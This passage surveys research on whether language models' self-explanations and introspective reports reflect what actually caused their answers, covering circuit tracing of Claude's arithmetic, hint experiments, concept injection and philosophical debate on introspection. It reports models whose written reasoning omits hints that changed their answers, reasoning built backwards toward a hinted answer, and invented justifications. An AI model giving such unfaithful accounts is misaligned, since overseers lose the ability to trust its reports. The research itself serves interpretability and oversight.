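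Friedman and Duede don't reject work on mechanisms, and their examples show that a wider range of behaviour can both suggest what to look for inside a model and correct mistaken accounts of what researchers find there. It can't always replace looking more closely. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, the small model that had always answered YES went from 50 to 82 percent correct. This showed, without any probe, that the model could distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but the answers alone couldn't show whether the examples had taught it to do so. The margins suggest that the examples had mostly corrected a bias towards YES instead. They ranked the conclusions about as well as before (0.89, compared with 0.88), but their average had moved from 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off to almost exactly on it. Finding this out required the model's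 output probabilities but not its activations.

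## Can a model's own account reveal what caused its answer?

Language models readily explain their answers when asked, but an explanation is another output. It could come from the process it describes, or from what the model has learned about how people explain themselves. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compares that computation with the model's own explanation.

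Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them.

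Anyone who followed Claude's explanation would get 95, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't show that the explanation is wrong about how Claude got the answer. The evidence against the explanation comes from the tracing, which captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may include artefacts of the tools. Claude may also have thought it was being asked how to add two numbers, not how it had added them.

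Some accounts are more accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found activations representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. An explanation of "Austin" that mentioned Texas would therefore have been correct.

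### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another test of a model's account changes only the input and needs no access to the model's activations. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C more often with the hint, the hint affects its answers, and researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

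Models choose their words partly at random, so a single switch to C could be chance. Suppose a model picks C 10 percent of the time without the hint and 70 percent of the time with it. If the hint never stops the model from picking C, it caused 60 of every 70 C answers. If only a quarter of the C answers mention the hint, then at least 70 percent of the answers it caused don't mention it.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. These rates may not hold for newer models.

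Leaving out a hint doesn't make an account false, since any short explanation omits most causes. A model may also mention a hint it didn't use, so the comparison without the hint matters. The method finds only causes that the experimenters thought to plant. No hint in the question would have revealed the two paths Claude uses to add numbers.

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, written reasoning can help cause a model's answer, because the model reads it before answering. This is true even when the reasoning conceals where the answer came from. Anthropic traced a case in which Claude received an incorrect hint about a hard mathematics problem and worked backwards to find steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Deleting those steps might well have changed the answer, but someone reading them would have thought that Claude had worked forwards from the problem.

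### Adding a pattern and asking about it

To test whether a model can report an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. In experiments first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such a state by adding a known pattern to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). This technique is called *concept injection*.

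A self-report has to meet four criteria before Lindsey counts it as introspective:

1. It is accurate.
2. It is grounded in the state it describes, and would change if that state did.
3. The state's influence is internal, so the model isn't working out its state by reading its own earlier output.
4. It comes from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from an impulse to say "love".

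A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model meets Lindsey's first criterion, because the description is accurate. It probably doesn't meet the second, which requires the description to be caused by what it describes, since the model may only be repeating what training taught it. This is much like a veridical hallucination, in which what a person seems to see matches the scene but isn't caused by it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet the fourth criterion, which requires a model to represent its own state internally and base its description on that representation.

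Lindsey obtained a pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half the trials. Lindsey added the pattern to the activations at one layer while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

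A model with "bread" added to its activations will tend to say "bread" whether or not it detects the injection, so naming the concept is weak evidence of detection. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

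In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The pattern affected the model's wording but not its answer about whether it had detected anything. Much stronger injections made the models incoherent.

Several controls address simpler explanations. Injections didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers "no", which is evidence against a general bias towards "yes". The model also still detected injections in 18 percent of 50 trials when Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could have talked about an injected concept such as bread without claiming a detection. It noticed random patterns less often, in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength.

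Lindsey also tested whether the model could report its intentions, by putting an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into its reply and asking whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the activations before that point, the model more often said it had meant to say the word, and invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended on the model's earlier internal state, as grounding requires, but it was false because Lindsey had chosen the word. Tampering with a model's internal state can thus make a grounded report misleading.

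### A default "no" and what overrides it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found two groups of internal features. The first group, in the layers just after the injection, responds to unusual activity, each feature along its own preferred direction. When these features are active, they suppress a second group in later layers, which the researchers call gates. The gates promote the answer "no", so suppressing them lets the model report a detection.

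Interventions on the gates support this account. The model detected 39.5 percent of injections in one test, but only 10.1 percent when the researchers reset the gates to the values they have without an injection. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model report one in up to 25.1 percent of cases. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it. Resetting them had less effect on how often the model could name the injected concept when made to guess, which fell from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Noticing an injection and naming the concept seem to rely on largely separate processes.

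The ability depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After further training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After further training, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version often answers "yes", but no more often when there is something to detect. The developers of another model, OLMo, have released versions from several stages of its training. Real detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; training on example answers alone didn't produce it. For the last row, Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts or internal states also suppresses correct reports.

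The wording of the prompt can also hide the ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model reported only 0.3 percent of them. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its middle layers showed signs of having detected one. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

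### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9 percent of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9 percent of trials, and the figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7 and 12.9 percent.

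Qwen guessed "apple" in three quarters of its wrong answers, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partly identified the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cello" for "violin". Correct names also appeared later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones, after as many as 43 words on average compared with about 12. These results fit the idea that the model detects a disturbance, starts to guess, and sometimes produces the right word because the injection keeps making that word more likely.

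To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. When the injection was in earlier layers, stopping it made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. The earlier layers also had the best evidence of introspection, so continued injection can't be the whole explanation there.

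Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's own account can reveal what caused its answer. They injected one of nine concepts into a model, and the model's choices among the nine carried 1.05 bits of information about which one it was, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection can make a word more likely even if the model doesn't recognise the injected concept as the content of a thought.

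### Detection or inference?

A model might infer that something has happened to it without detecting the injected state directly, much as a person might infer from their shaky handwriting that they are nervous. With "bread" in its activations, the model may expect text about baking, find the ordinary question surprising and conclude that something is wrong. According to Macar and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald found in an earlier version of their paper that this kind of inference could explain some but not all of the behaviour.

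That earlier version also compared questions about the model itself with questions about another model. An injected model that detected its own states directly should report an injection in itself but not in the other model, about which it had no evidence. Qwen did show this gap when the injection was in certain early layers, and the researchers took it as a sign of direct access. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about Qwen itself in a similarly long prompt, Qwen reported injections about as rarely as it had for the other model, so they withdrew the conclusion. A shorter question about another model brought part of the gap back, but they thought the results depended too much on the wording to reinstate the conclusion.

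At many other layers, injected models said that the other model had received an injection about as often as they said it of themselves. Even at one of the best settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials when the prompt suggested that it might. It also agreed in 16.3 percent of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this, so a tendency to say "yes" doesn't fully explain those reports. But because the false claims appeared only when an injection had already disturbed the model, finding no false alarms without an injection is too weak a control.

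Macar and colleagues also discuss a problem that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call *causal bypassing*. An intervention may produce both an internal state and an accurate report of it, without the state causing the report. With the decoy device, for example, if someone switches on the lamp and sets the timer to "on" with the same movement, the camera signal and the report will both change, but the signal won't have caused the report. Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the best existing safeguard, because a pattern for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of having received an injection.

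The gates in Gemma make bypassing less likely, since they link the disturbance to the report step by step. It's still unclear whether the model detects the disturbance or infers it, because the features that suppress the gates could be responding to the injected pattern itself or to its clash with the surrounding text. Either way, this happens before the model has written anything, so the model isn't reading its state from its own words.

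### What should count as introspection?

Some philosophers and AI researchers would count a model's report as introspective even if the model bases it on its own words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

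Comșa and Shanahan illustrate this with two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. They attribute the description to imitation of human writers.

The second case concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If word i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

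pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A word that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5, but only about twice as likely at 1.5. Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature it wrote a plain fact and answered "low", and at a high one it wrote something whimsical and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the judgement.

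Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various sampling temperatures. The models nearly always judged their temperature low after a factual sentence and high after a crazy one, regardless of the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models.

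Song and colleagues prefer a definition on which introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. This definition captures why self-reports would be useful, but whether a model meets it depends on what the outsider can see. A user who sees only text can't detect an injection before the model mentions it, but a researcher who can read the activations might detect it more reliably than the model does and with less computation.

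The philosopher Daria Zakharova rejects the lightweight account on other grounds. Human introspection seems to rule out mistakes about whose state is being reported. Someone who feels hungry, for example, can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is somebody else's. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that a model judging temperature from a piece of text could make this mistake, because the text could have come from another system. Concept injection avoids this problem, since the model answers before there is any text to judge. But the injected models that reported an injection in another model seem to have made the mistake Zakharova describes.

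Zakharova also argues that introspection requires a subject who persists over time, while a language model has only a written record of the conversation. The experiment with the unintended word complicates this claim, because the two conversations had the same text but the model's answer depended on what Lindsey had done to its earlier activations. In normal use, however, the model could recompute those activations from the text, so they are far from the connected memories and beliefs that Zakharova has in mind.

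Her remaining objection is that the lightweight account covers too much, because many systems monitor themselves but plainly don't introspect, such as a phone that displays its battery level. But people can rely on the display because the battery's charge controls it, whether or not the phone introspects. Someone who wants to know what caused a model's answer needs the same kind of causal link between that cause and the model's account, and can leave open whether the model is a subject.

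How human a report sounds doesn't show whether that link exists. Models learn from many human descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and can produce similar descriptions without a similar process. Zakharova compares this to a fictional character's diary, which may be full of self-examination although the character doesn't exist. Block's lookup table could likewise describe Aunt Bertha's moods exactly as she would. A model may also make the same mistakes as people through a different mechanism. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people as explaining their own behaviour with plausible stories, and Lederman and Mahowald note that their models resemble people in this way. The resemblance suggests one way that human introspection could work, but testing that would require experiments on people.
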